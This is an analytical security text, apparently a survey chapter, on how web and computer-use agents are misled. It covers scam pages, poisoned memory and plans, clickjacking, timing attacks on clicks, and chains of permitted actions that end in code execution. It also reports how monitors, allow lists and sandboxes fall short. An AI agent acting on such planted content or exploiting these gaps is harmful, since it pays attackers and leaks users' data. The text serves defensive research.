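A fraudulent page can mislead an agent without addressing the model. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) call this AgentBait in *When Bots Take the Bait*. Their attacker runs a malicious site or places content on a legitimate one through an advertisement or a compromised component. The page uses methods used to defraud people, such as a forged identity, false urgency, claims that everyone else has complied, a promised reward, or an extra step in a form. The attacker wants the agent to grant a permission, download a file, or disclose personal or financial data.

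The researchers created 500 tasks by combining five forms of persuasion, four goals, five everyday settings and five patterns of conflict. They ran these on five agent frameworks (Browser Use, Skyvern-AI, Agent-E, LiteWebAgent and SeeAct), each with GPT-4o. On average, 67.5% of attacks succeeded, and the frameworks differed little, from 62.6% for Skyvern-AI to 72.0% for LiteWebAgent. SeeAct had standing instructions to stop when an action was harmful, but 65.6% of attacks on it still succeeded.

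The patterns of conflict are the most informative part of the design. Each task gave the agent a goal and some background facts, such as a colleague's email address or a bank's real domain. Wu and colleagues use $\alpha$ to record whether the page's claims contradicted those facts and $\gamma$ to record how the requested action related to the goal. Average success rates were as follows:

| Requested action | Claims contradict known facts ($\alpha = 0$) | Claims contradict nothing known ($\alpha = 1$) |
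|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with the user's goal ($\gamma = -1$) | 53.4% | 55.4% |
| Appears to fit but goes too far ($\gamma = 0$) | 72.4% | 75.2% |
| Fits the user's goal ($\gamma = +1$) | 81.0% | Not an attack |

The agents paid some attention to whether an action suited the goal, since attack success rose by about 20 percentage points between the first two rows. They made almost no use of the facts they had been told, since a page that contradicted those facts misled them nearly as often as one they could not check.

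If the agent knows the supplier's real address, a forged invoice belongs in the bottom-left cell, which has the highest success rate in the table. The employee wants a payment made and the email is a request for one, but the sender's address is wrong. However, none of the five settings was a payment task, and requests for sensitive data such as bank card numbers succeeded 56.4% of the time, less often than other requests.

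Wu and colleagues also varied the wording at the end of a course registration form. When the text described further steps as part of registering for the user's chosen course, 78.4% of attacks succeeded. When it mentioned a different course, the rate fell to 48.4%. With no persuasive text, the rate was still 55.0%, so in more than half of these runs the form's request alone was enough to make the agent do what the attacker wanted. All the framework percentages are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests only a dozen or so runs per condition, so the smaller differences may be noise.

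Signs of authority also helped the attacks. When the researchers removed words such as "official" and "government" from pages with forged identities, average attack success fell by 14.3%, and by 30.8% for Agent-E. On 104 test pages copied from 26 real websites, success was 12.4% lower than on the simplified pages. Much of that drop came from agents that crashed, navigated to the wrong place or failed to operate the page. Among attacks that either succeeded or were explicitly refused, more than 70% still succeeded.

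AgentBait was published in 2026, but its rates are already out of date because they come from GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. Refusals accounted for about 72% of the failed attacks, so a model that refuses more readily could have produced quite different totals.

Similar tricks have worked on commercial products. *Scamlexity*, a report by the security company Guardio on its tests of agentic browsers, describes familiar scams that deceived the agent instead of the user. CyberInsider reports that in one test, Perplexity's Comet received a fake bank email, followed the link and presented the fake login page as legitimate, without checking the domain or showing the user the sender's address. The agent missed the clue in that address and also kept it from the user, who might have noticed it. Guardio sells security products, and its demonstration doesn't establish how often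 Comet would fail.

*WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* (May 2026) builds a wider threat model around such attacks. Earlier work modelled a browser agent as something that sees a page and then acts on it, and *WAAA* extends that model to all the components of a browser. It treats the agent as a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. In this case, the agent can't distinguish the steps of its task from a traditional web attack.

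The threat model yields 20 attacks, some from the older web and some specific to language models, and the researchers implemented 18 of them. They found that ten older web threats can return, often in a stronger form, once untrusted page content can influence an agent. They then successfully repeated 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors. The results fall into five major failure modes, and the researchers conclude that agentic browsers need a new architecture before they are ready for the current web.

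That the attacks worked across vendors is good evidence that the problem doesn't come from one company's training. It shows that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. *WAAA* also claims that earlier security work on agentic browsers looked only at prompt injection, which is too strong given Guardio's tests.

Research suggests that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4o. *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam* reports that deceptive sites were highly effective at extracting users' most sensitive personal data from frontier web agents. Its benchmark has 91 attacker-controlled environments and ten harmless counterparts. *ScamWorld* (2026) uses more realistic test sites, built from websites that people had reported as scams. About half of those pages already contained at least part of the fraudulent claim the test needed, and the researchers added it to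 the others.

*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested ten frontier models in Chinese and English, and GPT-6 in Chinese only. When the researchers combined social engineering with prompt injection, some models' vulnerability changed much more than others'. They take this as a sign that resisting social engineering and resisting prompt injection are separate abilities. If so, a model that has learned to ignore planted commands may still pay a fake supplier, and a vendor's good score on prompt injection is weak evidence that its model will resist invoice fraud.

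### Memory and plans that carry an injection forward

An agent that stores a history of earlier work can act on an injection long after leaving the page that contained it. Patlan and colleagues represent this as a change to the history, $h_t \oplus \delta_h$, and distinguish two ways of making that change.

In the indirect method, the agent reads planted content during one task, saves some of it, and retrieves it during another. Patlan and some of the same colleagues had earlier demonstrated this on ElizaOS, an agent platform for cryptocurrency. They planted instructions in a shared conversation history, which later caused the agent to redirect other users' transactions to the attacker's wallets. In the invoice task, the agent might save a note that the supplier has changed banks. A month later, the supplier sends a genuine invoice, so scanning that day's email would find nothing wrong, but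 the agent relies on the saved note and pays the attacker.

An attacker can edit the agent's stored memory directly, for instance through poorly protected files on the user's device, a cloud service that holds the agent's context, or a compromised browser extension. This requires more access than controlling the content the agent reads.

Some agents keep no memory between tasks but still store a plan during each one. Agent-E has a planner, which breaks the request into ordered steps, and a separate component that carries them out in the browser. After each step, the planner checks progress and adjusts the plan if necessary. Patlan and colleagues tested an attack they call plan injection, in which an attacker inserts steps into that plan. Agent-E discards the plan when the task ends, so the inserted steps persist from page to page but not into the next task. A product that saved plans for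 recurring work would carry them into later tasks.

They compared three kinds of inserted step. A non-contextual step has nothing to do with the request. A task-aligned step concerns the same subject. A context-chained step adds an intermediate stage that makes the attacker's goal look like a natural continuation. For each of four goals, the researchers wrote 15 test cases and ran each five times on Agent-E, with GPT-4o as the planner:

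| Attacker's goal | Non-contextual | Task-aligned | Context-chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an opinion | 70.7% | 94.7% | Not tested |
| Change a factual answer | 0% | 18.7% | Not tested |
| Send out private data | 0% | 35.6% | 53.3% |

For the fourth goal, inserting an advertisement, the task-aligned version succeeded in 78.7% of runs.

The planner evidently rejected steps unrelated to the request, at least when they involved private data. It was much less able to reject steps that had a plausible reason. The low rate for factual answers gives little reason to think the invoice task is safe. The model could check facts such as which country has the largest population against its own knowledge or the web, but it has no such knowledge of a supplier's account number.

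A second experiment tested the tags and safety guidelines on 45 tasks based on real websites. These defenses had worked well against prompt injection, but context-chained changes to stored context still extracted private data in 46% of cases on Agent-E. The equivalent attack on the memory of Browser-use, which has no separate planner, succeeded in 63% of cases. Agent-E's extra planning layer gave more protection against the simpler task-aligned version, which succeeded in 20.6% of cases, compared with 31% on Browser-use.

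In these experiments the researchers altered the stored context directly, so the rates describe what an agent does once a false entry is in place, not how often an email or a web page could put one there. Patlan and colleagues call this the weakest form of context manipulation because the attacker cannot change the user's request or the pages the agent visits. But the attacker still needs to write to the agent's storage, which someone who can only send an email can't do. The models were GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so these figures are also out of date.

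The tags failed because they mark content that arrives from the web, while a corrupted plan or memory reaches the agent as its own earlier work. This problem doesn't depend on the model's age. To treat the saved bank details with suspicion next month, the agent would need a record that they came from an email. That record would have to be stored with the note and out of the attacker's reach.

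## How can a correct decision end in the wrong click?

Suppose nothing in the email has misled the agent. It has the right supplier, the right amount and the account number the company already holds, and it decides to click "Pay". The command it issues may contain only a pair of screen coordinates. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on Android phones, points out that the system delivers such a click to whatever occupies those coordinates when the click arrives.

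Interface-action binding is the guarantee that a click acts on the object the agent intended and has the effect shown on the screen. Jones and colleagues consider weak binding one of the main design flaws of current agents. The binding can break without any change in the agent's plan, either because a control does something other than what the screen shows or because the screen changes after the agent has looked at it.

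An agent can also miss its target by accident. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Confused Deputy*, treat such misses as a security problem too, because a hijacked click looks like an accidental miss in the logs. They also showed that a compromised agent program could swap the images of two buttons in the screenshot before the model received it, so the model aimed at "Acknowledge Alert" but reset an administrator's credentials. This attack requires control of the software around the model, which a content attacker does not have.

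### A button that does something else

Clickjacking is older than computer-use agents. *Clickjacking* (Huang, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2012) uses the term for attacks in which one site tricks a user into clicking a control that belongs to another. One widespread version placed an invisible Facebook "Like" button over an offer of a free iPad, so people who clicked the offer endorsed the attacker's page. The same-origin policy doesn't prevent this, because the click comes from the user rather than from a script on the attacker's site.

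In another version, closer to the invoice task, the attacker's page displays a genuine payment dialog in a frame and covers the recipient and the amount, but leaves the real "Pay" button visible. A user who clicks the button makes the payment without seeing those details.

Jones and colleagues at Microsoft tried clickjacking on OpenAI's Operator. They built a blog page with one visible button, "Enter the blog", and aligned the button with a hidden form from another site that triggered a simulated payment. The user asked Operator to enter the blog and summarise the latest post. Operator clicked the button, and the form went through in the user's signed-in session without a confirmation request. They reported the flaw to OpenAI, whose Operator team has since introduced mitigations.

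This is one demonstration with no success rate, and it doesn't show that agents are easier to fool than people. Huang and colleagues tested three new forms of clickjacking on paid volunteers and had success rates of 43%, 47% and 98%.

Jones and colleagues attribute their result to a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap: the agent clicks based on an earlier snapshot, and the page may have changed since. But the test they describe did not require the page to change. The hidden form was in place both when Operator looked and when it clicked, so a fresh screenshot taken just before the click would have shown the same harmless button.

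Huang and colleagues had already separated these cases. Visual integrity means that users can fully see the control they are about to activate. Temporal integrity means that they have had enough time to understand what they are clicking. An attacker violates temporal integrity by swapping in a different control just before the click, and this swap is the only case they compare to a TOCTOU flaw. Under their definitions, the Operator test is a failure of visual integrity, a mismatch between appearance and function.

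*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) nevertheless repeats this label, describing the overlay as an exploit of the time gap. The label matters when choosing a defence, because a faster agent, or one that looked twice, would have made the same payment. One fix that Jones and colleagues recommend does address the mismatch, by checking at the moment of the click that a control's appearance agrees with what the page's code will do.

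A site can protect itself more simply by blocking other pages from embedding it, so an attacker can't place its forms beneath a decoy. This works equally well for agents and people because the browser applies the block before either looks at the page. It doesn't suit controls designed for embedding, such as the "Like" button, and Huang and colleagues got around it with a pop-up window that appeared between the first and second clicks of a double-click.

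They also built a prototype that checks a control the site has marked as sensitive before delivering a click to it. The prototype compares what the screen shows at that spot with the control as the browser would draw it alone. If the two differ, the browser cancels the click. The comparison took at most about 31 milliseconds. It doesn't depend on who is clicking, so it should also work for an agent, although the prototype ran on Internet Explorer 9 and wasn't designed for agents.

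### A page that changes while the agent is planning

The term TOCTOU (time of check to time of use) comes from operating systems. A program checks that a user may open a file, then opens it by name. Between the two steps, an attacker can make the name point to a different file. An agent has a similar gap between observing the screen and clicking, while the model is reasoning.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the flaw with two page states, $s_c$ at the time of the check and $s_u$ at the time of use. $\mathrm{Bind}(a, s)$ is the element or value that action $a$ refers to when the page is in state $s$. The flaw occurs when

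$$s_c \neq s_u \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_c) \neq \mathrm{Bind}(a, s_u)$$

A change elsewhere on the page meets only the first condition. Both are met when an advertisement loads late and covers the link the agent was about to click, as Jiang and colleagues observed on the Forbes homepage.

The study tested ten open-source agents on nine purpose-built pages that changed on a fixed schedule, and on five real websites. The attacker controls the page but not the agent, and uses no prompt injection.

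| What changes while the agent plans | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A subscription pop-up covers the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| The data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| The validity of a step | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use withstood the layout changes because they select an element in the page's structure instead of a point on the screen. If the element disappears, the action usually fails instead of landing on a neighbouring element. Midscene also reads the page's structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed. So for layout changes, how an agent acts matters more than how it observes the page. Neither helps when the correct button now does something different.

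The finding that all ten agents are vulnerable covers a wide range of harm. An expired password leads to a failed login, which wastes time but sends no money. In two of the five real-website cases, the agent reported a share price or a Bitcoin price that was a few seconds old. The tests recorded whether the mismatch occurred, not what an attacker could have gained from it. Of the three types, changed data is the most worrying for the invoice task. If the accounting page refreshes and selects a different payee, the agent can press the correct button and pay the wrong company.

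### The same gap on a desktop

On a desktop, other programs can also change what lies under the pointer between an agent's screenshot and its click. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten tasks in an Ubuntu virtual machine and found that it averaged 6.51 seconds, ranging from 3.18 to 13.23. Qian and colleagues measured similar delays of 4.18 to 15.43 seconds across six Android agents, and Jiang and colleagues put planning time in a browser at around ten seconds.

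Xu tried three kinds of attack, each starting one second after the agent's screenshot. In the first, a new window appeared. In the second, an already open but hidden window moved in front of a "Place Order" button. In the third, a transparent layer inside the web page became active, caught the click and sent the order form to the attacker. The table shows how often each attack captured the click, with 45 trials for each figure.

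| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new window fills the screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A hidden window rises over the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| A transparent layer activates in the page | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Smaller pop-ups captured no clicks from Claude, though a dialog in the middle of the screen usually stopped it from continuing.

The rate for Qwen3.6-plus was 0% because Xu had positioned the hidden window where Claude usually clicked, and Qwen clicked slightly lower. The result therefore doesn't show that Qwen resists the attack. Xu expects that an attacker who studied where each model clicks would restore the high rate, but didn't test this.

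All three attacks require code running in the user's desktop session, such as a malicious application or browser extension. This rules out an attacker who can only send an email, and an attacker with that access can often do damage without the agent. More attackers could use the third method, because the owner of a hostile page could make the same kind of change from inside the page. The test program also had the exact time of the agent's screenshot, so these figures apply to an attacker with perfect timing.

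### Why timing beats chance

Harmless changes don't wait for the agent to look away. If they arrive at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the probability that at least one falls within a gap of length $\tau$ is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

If the screen changes at random, once a minute on average, the probability that it changes during a 3-second gap between the screenshot and the click is $1 - e^{-0.05}$, or about 4.9%. For a 0.1-second gap, it is about 0.17%. Over a task of 20 clicks, each with a 3-second gap, the probability of at least one such change is about 63%, though most changes will not affect the button being clicked.

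An attacker chooses when the change happens. If it comes one second after the screenshot, it falls inside every gap longer than a second, and the shortest gap that Xu measured was more than three seconds. The probability of the change falling inside the gap is then 100%, whether the gap lasts three seconds or thirteen.

To do this, the attacker has to know roughly when the agent looks. Qian and colleagues note that an attacker can rehearse on a similar device to learn an agent's usual delays, and a web page can count from the moment it loads. Rough knowledge is enough. Jiang and colleagues model an attacker who knows only that the vulnerable interval starts somewhere between times $a$ and $b$, with every moment equally likely. If the interval has length $w$, the best single attempt succeeds with probability

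$$p_{\max} = \min\left(1,\ \frac{w}{b-a}\right)$$

Suppose the attacker's uncertainty spans five seconds. A 3-second gap then gives a 60% chance of success, and a 0.1-second gap gives 2%. Both are about twelve times the rate for random changes. A 6.51-second gap, the average on Xu's desktop, is longer than the five-second span, so success is certain.

Shortening the gap therefore greatly reduces the risk from a timed attack, but not to the level of accidents. Jiang and colleagues tested a defence that left a gap of 0.13 seconds. Their formula gives a maximum success rate of 2.6% for the attacker when planning takes 10 to 15 seconds. In their trials, an attacker who always changed the page after 13 seconds succeeded 2 times in 1,000, and one who picked a random moment succeeded 3 times. At the lower rate, a page that received 10,000 visits from agents would still capture about 20 clicks.

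### Looking again just before the click

The defence in that test is a monitor inside the page. When the agent observes the page, the monitor starts recording added or removed elements, changes to text and important attributes, and changes in size. Just before the agent acts, the software checks the record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added the monitor to a sample agent published by OpenAI and ran all 14 cases ten times each. The flaw appeared in every case without the monitor and in none with it, and the monitor added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A written warning to the model about pages that change made no measurable difference. This is unsurprising, since the model can't react to something that happens after its last observation.

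The zero measures flaws prevented, not tasks completed. An agent whose password has expired is still locked out after the monitor cancels its action. The monitor also reacts to changes unrelated to the click. With ten seconds of planning and one recorded change a minute, it would cancel about 15% of actions, and an advertisement that rotated every five seconds could make it cancel nearly all of them. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the unnecessary alerts but don't measure how common they are. The monitor covers only frames from the page's own origin, so it could miss changes to a payment form that another company supplies in a frame.

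Xu's defence instead takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the first, checking a small square around the target and then the rest of the display. It also looks for new windows with suspicious titles. With Claude, it stopped all 135 trials with new windows and all 45 with the hidden window, and it added less than 0.1 seconds. However, 90 of the 135 trials involved the smaller pop-ups, which had never redirected a click. With Qwen3.6-plus, it missed one full-screen window, which had closed by itself before the check.

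The screenshot comparison failed against the transparent layer, which has no visible pixels and so leaves the two screenshots identical. It stopped 1 of 45 trials with Claude, and only because an unrelated animation changed the screen. Xu suggests adding a check of the page's structure, which is roughly what the browser monitor does, but leaves that to future work. The browser monitor can't detect a desktop window that rises over the browser.

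Xu saw no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker, but that is too few trials to show that false alarms are rare. A check that wrongly stopped 5% of actions would still produce no false alarms in 30 trials about 21% of the time. The check cancels a click if more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change. On a full-HD screen, that is roughly a square 64 pixels wide, smaller than many animated advertisements.

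Both defences compare the current state with a recent one, so both would have let the Operator overlay through. Liu and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need an earlier state. A separate program compares the image around the click with stored examples of permitted and restricted buttons, and examines the agent's written reasoning for dangerous intent. It takes about 14 milliseconds per click. On 260 screenshots of professional software with simulated misses, the best version let through 12.6% of the wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of the right ones.

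In a test of 20 scenarios, checking images alone caught none of the dangerous actions behind plain buttons such as "Send" or "Confirm", while checking the agent's reasoning text caught all of them. But neither check can detect clickjacking, because the button looks harmless and the agent intends to do something harmless. Detecting the Operator overlay requires knowing which element will receive the click and which site it belongs to, and that information is available from the browser but not from a screenshot.

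### What an atomic check-and-act would require

An operation is atomic if nothing else can happen partway through it. Operating systems use this idea to defend against file attacks by letting a program hold on to the file itself instead of its name, or check and open the file in a single system call. Browsers offer agents nothing similar. They treat an agent's clicks like any others, and the page's scripts keep running while the agent plans.

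Jiang and colleagues suggest two additions to browsers. The first is a brief freeze, during which part of a page can't change. The freeze couldn't reasonably last through ten seconds of planning, so the agent or its software would have to look at the page again once the freeze began. The second is a conditional click, which the agent submits with a statement of what must still be true, such as the target's identity and position. The browser clicks only if the statement holds, and otherwise reports a failure so that the agent can look again.

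A conditional click prevents only the errors that its conditions check for. For the invoice, the conditions would have to cover the payee, the account number, the amount and the button. Also requiring the click to reach the accounting site's own form would block clicks on an overlay like the one in the Operator test, even though nothing on that page changed. Conditions that covered the whole page would fail whenever an advertisement refreshed. The desktop would need an equivalent, because a browser can't check a window that another program places on top of it.

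Even when the page is frozen, data on the server can change. In one of the ticket tests, the price rose and the purchase page didn't show it. To keep the agent from buying at the new price, the seller's server would have to receive the price the agent saw and reject the order if that price no longer applied.

Jiang and colleagues also consider having a model compare the result of each action with what the agent intended. This could catch a wrong click of either kind, but it would require another observation and another model call for every step. The check would also happen only after the click, and some payments can't be reversed.

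## What does a virtual machine contain, and what does it leave exposed?

Some wrong actions will get past every check on the model and on each click, so a company also has to limit what those actions can reach. Companies usually do this by running the agent in a container or a virtual machine, isolated from the employee's own programs and files.

### What each layer separates

The innermost layer is the browser's own sandbox, which runs each page's code in processes with very few rights, so a script can reach a file or a camera only through the rest of the browser. Those processes still depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices.

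A container encloses whole programs and gives them their own view of files, processes and the network, but all containers on a computer share one kernel, whereas each virtual machine (VM) has its own. Beneath the VMs, a program called a hypervisor gives each one simulated hardware and divides the real processor and memory among them. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, a guide to isolating its coding agent Claude Code, ranks a dedicated VM as the most strongly isolated of the options it compares.

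| Layer | What it separates | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Browser sandbox | A page's code from the computer's files and devices | The browser and the computer's kernel |
| Container | A group of programs, with their files and network connections | The host computer's kernel |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system | The hypervisor and the physical hardware |

An attacker can escape a container through a flaw in the kernel it shares with the host, but escaping a VM normally takes a flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware, which is harder to find.

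A computer-use agent weakens the browser sandbox more than the outer layers. The sandbox restricts the page, but the agent works outside the sandbox, using the same menus, download buttons and file dialogs as a person. If text on a page can steer the agent, whoever wrote the text can use those controls without breaking the sandbox.

### What crosses the boundary by design

A VM with no connections would protect the employee's laptop very well, but the agent inside it couldn't read an email. Someone has to connect the VM to outside systems before the agent can do any work.

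For the invoice task, the signed-in session is the most important exposure. Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* covers Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, and lists invoice processing as one use for its computer-use tool. One option is a hosted browser on a machine that Microsoft manages, which has no access to the company's resources. Another is a pool of cloud PCs, where a work account gives the agent access to Microsoft 365, SharePoint and Azure. That access lets the agent do company work, but it also exposes company data. Both options are in preview, and Microsoft advises against using the hosted browser for production work.

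Shared folders are another opening. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a Windows preview in which an agent can read and write in six personal folders, including Documents and Downloads, where a saved invoice is likely to be. A writable folder can also let an attack escape the sandbox later, even if the sandbox works as designed. Anthropic warns that if a sandboxed session can write to the places where Claude Code keeps its settings, it can leave commands there that run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts the program.

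Many VM programs share a clipboard between the laptop and the VM, so a password the employee copies on the laptop may also be available inside the VM. Data can also leave the VM through the clipboard. Jones and colleagues found that agents frequently leaked internal material, especially their written reasoning, through clipboards, logs and files.

Anthropic points out that any environment that allows outgoing network traffic can leak whatever the agent can read. The standard remedy is an allow list, which for the invoice task would contain the webmail and accounting sites. This blocks a direct connection to an attacker's server, but the agent can still use the permitted webmail site to email the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

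Allow lists also differ in what they block. Copilot Studio's list stops an agent from acting on unlisted websites but not from opening them, according to Microsoft documentation quoted by Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog. Opening a page can leak data, because the data can be included in the address. Pluto Security, a security firm, reports that web search in Anthropic's Cowork bypasses the network controls. Anthropic documents this, but Pluto Security thinks customers could easily miss it.

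Stored credentials are easier to keep outside the virtual machine. In Anthropic's cloud sessions for Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox holds the user's GitHub token and issues narrower credentials for use inside. An agent that logs in through the screen has no such protection unless its developer builds it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, suggests putting the username and password in the prompt if the model has to log in, which places them in the same context as any text an attacker has planted. The guide also warns that working in applications that require a login increases the risk from prompt injection. OpenAI tells developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots.

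### A forged invoice doesn't need an escape

Suppose the company runs the agent in a VM with a new browser profile, no shared folders, and a firewall that allows only the webmail and the accounting site. The employee signs in to both.

The agent then pays the forged invoice. Every connection goes to an approved site, and the hypervisor works as designed. The company still loses the money because it was in a bank account outside the VM, and the accounting site accepts payment instructions from any browser with a valid session.

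Chen and colleagues' survey on securing computer-use agents distinguishes the action a model selects from the permission the system exercises. A click is the same action in any VM, but it can move money only if someone has connected the agent to a signed-in account. In the survey's scheme, this happens at deployment, before the agent has read any email.

The VM does stop an attacker who controls the agent from reading the rest of the employee's files, installing software on the laptop or using the sites open in the employee's own browser. The operator can also delete a VM that the agent has damaged and start another.

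But isolation can make the payment less safe if the company treats it as a reason to show the employee fewer permission prompts. Anthropic tells Claude Code users who switch off these prompts to run the agent inside an isolation boundary, since nothing else then protects their system. That is reasonable for a coding agent, because much of the risk is to the computer it runs on. When an agent is signed in to an accounting site, the prompt protects the company's money, and a VM can't replace it.

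### How permitted steps can add up to code execution

In remote code execution, an attacker gets someone else's computer to run a program the attacker chose. This usually requires a software flaw, but Jones and colleagues describe a way to do it using only a series of permitted actions. A desktop lets its user download, save and open files, and change settings. Each action is usually harmless, but some sequences end with the computer running the attacker's code.

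A person could do the same thing by accident, but only by following a fairly long set of odd instructions. An agent inherits every permission of its environment and can carry out a plan with many steps without the boredom or suspicion that might stop a person. A safeguard that checks one action at a time has nothing to block, because the harm comes from the combination. Sandbox rules are weak for a related reason, which is that their designers expected programs to behave in fixed ways and didn't forbid every path a planning agent might find.

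The Microsoft team demonstrated this on Operator, which ran in a hardened version of the Chromium browser inside a container. The attacker controlled only a technical forum post that included a screenshot. The agent read the post as helpful advice and performed a series of ordinary browser and file operations, the last of which ran the attacker's code. The attack used no memory corruption or elevated privileges. Confirmation requests didn't stop it because they depended on the model's judgement of which actions were risky.

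The code ran inside the container, and Jones and colleagues don't claim to have escaped from it. The container limits the damage only partly, because code inside it can use whatever the container can. The team's test code was designed to contact an outside server, a connection that a strict allow list would have blocked. If an employee had signed in to webmail in the same container, such code might also have been able to copy the browser's cookies, and the attacker would no longer have needed the agent to get into the account.

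The team recommends two Chromium policy settings that stop websites from reading and writing local files. Blocking writes alone should have broken the attack chain, which depended on a website saving files to the machine. The team also recommends blocking the installation of web apps and forbidding writes to sensitive system folders. It reported the flaw to OpenAI, which has since strengthened the sandbox, blocked access to sensitive paths and filtered the creation of files that could cause lasting changes.

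These fixes suit an agent that is only supposed to browse, but many newer agents can run code from the start. OpenAI recommends that developers let GPT-6 Astra write scripts that operate the interface, although the older method of returning individual clicks and keystrokes still works. Anthropic's introductory example includes a command-line tool alongside the screen controls. An attacker who can steer one of these agents can have it run code directly, without an elaborate sequence of clicks. The developer therefore has to assume that the environment will at some point run hostile code, and choose the isolation layer and network rules accordingly.

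Grouped actions create a smaller version of the same problem. Claude can return several clicks and keystrokes in one response, and the developer's application runs them in order. Anthropic advises that applications which ask for human confirmation ask before each action, because one group can complete a multi-step task. If an application asked only once per response, a user who approved filling in a payment form could also be approving the payment.

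### What vendors recommend and what they build

The vendors' advice to developers is broadly similar. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists four precautions:

- run the agent in a dedicated VM or container with minimal privileges;
- avoid giving it sensitive data, such as login details;
- limit internet access to an allow list of domains;
- ask a person to confirm consequential decisions, including financial transactions.

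Read strictly, the second precaution rules out the invoice task, because the employee has to sign in to two accounts before it can begin. The fourth precaution suggests that Anthropic expects some developers to build payment agents anyway.

OpenAI also recommends an isolated browser or VM, confirmation, and an allow list that covers actions as well as sites. It adds limits on steps, time or cost. It tells developers to check the actual outcome instead of relying on the model's final answer. For an invoice, that would mean reading the payee's account number back from the accounting site after the agent reports success.

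OpenAI is more specific than Anthropic about what to leave out of a container. The example container in OpenAI's setup instructions cannot reach external sites, and developers must not give it personal files, credentials or the Docker socket. Programs use this socket to control Docker, a common system for running containers. A program with access to it could start a second container that can read the host's files, so exposing the socket can undo the separation. For internet tasks, OpenAI recommends a VM or an environment whose network rules allow only the necessary sites. For deployed services, it recommends isolated hosts or VMs.

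The products differ more than the advice does. On Windows, Microsoft's agent workspace gives each agent its own account and session, which Microsoft describes as more efficient than a full VM for common operations. The drawback is that the agent's session shares a kernel with the employee's. Microsoft last updated its description in December 2025, when the feature was an early preview, so the design may have changed.

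Cowork's desktop app uses a VM to run shell commands and the code Claude writes, but the agent's main program runs directly on the user's computer. Cowork's cloud sessions run on Anthropic's servers, in a temporary environment that cannot reach the user's network. But Pluto Security found that the connection to Chrome operates outside the VM, in the user's real browser, with its cookies and active sessions. An employee who had read that Cowork uses a VM could easily assume that the invoice task runs inside it, even though the webmail and the accounting site are open in ordinary Chrome.

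| Design | Isolation | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Example container from OpenAI | A container on the developer's computer | No external sites and no host files |
| Cowork cloud session from Anthropic | A temporary environment on Anthropic's servers | Not the user's computer or network |
| Cowork with Chrome, as described by Pluto Security | None for the browser | The user's cookies and active sessions |
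| Windows agent workspace from Microsoft | A separate account and session | Apps installed for all users, and six personal folders if the user allows it |
| Hosted browser from Microsoft | A machine that Microsoft manages | Websites and built-in Windows apps, but no company resources |
| Cloud PC pool from Microsoft | Cloud PCs under the company's own policies | Company resources, through a work account |

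No design in the table is best for every task. The example container is the most restrictive, but it couldn't load the supplier's email.

### Does the agent belong in the trusted computing base?

Which components have to be trusted depends on the security claim. One claim might be that nothing the agent does can alter the employee's laptop. If the agent runs in a vendor's VM, this claim depends on the hypervisor, the hardware, and the folder and network settings. The claim would hold even if an attacker controlled the model completely, so the model is outside the trusted computing base.

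A different claim is that the company pays only genuine suppliers. The hypervisor does nothing to enforce this, so the model stays in the trusted computing base unless another component checks the account number against the company's records.

Vendors mostly write as though the model were outside the trusted part of the system. Microsoft's principles for Windows state that agents are open to attack like any other user or software, and that their actions must be containable. Anthropic offers a classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user, but describes it as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary. Neither position settles who checks the payee when an agent makes a payment.

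An agent also includes an orchestrator, which carries out the model's commands and has to be correct even if nobody trusts the model. The desktop version of Cowork relies heavily on such software. The program that reads and writes the user's files runs outside the VM, and according to Anthropic a permission system in the application controls which folders it may use. The trusted computing base for the claim about the laptop therefore includes that permission system as well as the hypervisor. Claude Code's built-in sandbox has a similar gap, because it covers shell commands but not the agent's own file tools.

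Confidentiality also depends on the model vendor. Anthropic notes that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to its servers, or to another provider the customer has chosen, with or without a sandbox. A company that runs the VM on its own hardware therefore still sends the invoice and anything else the agent reads in the mailbox outside the company.

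## Whose authority does the agent act with, and who can tell?

When the agent pays the forged invoice, the accounting site can check that the employee's session is valid, but not whether the employee wanted the payment or a stranger's email led the agent to make it.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how this problem arose at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language, and Tymshare let it save them by giving it permission to write files in the compiler's directory. That directory also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the place to send debugging output, and the compiler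 overwrote the records.

The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy argues that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the extra permission. Checking file names wouldn't have fixed the problem. A list of forbidden names would need updating for every new sensitive file, and a ban on the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there.

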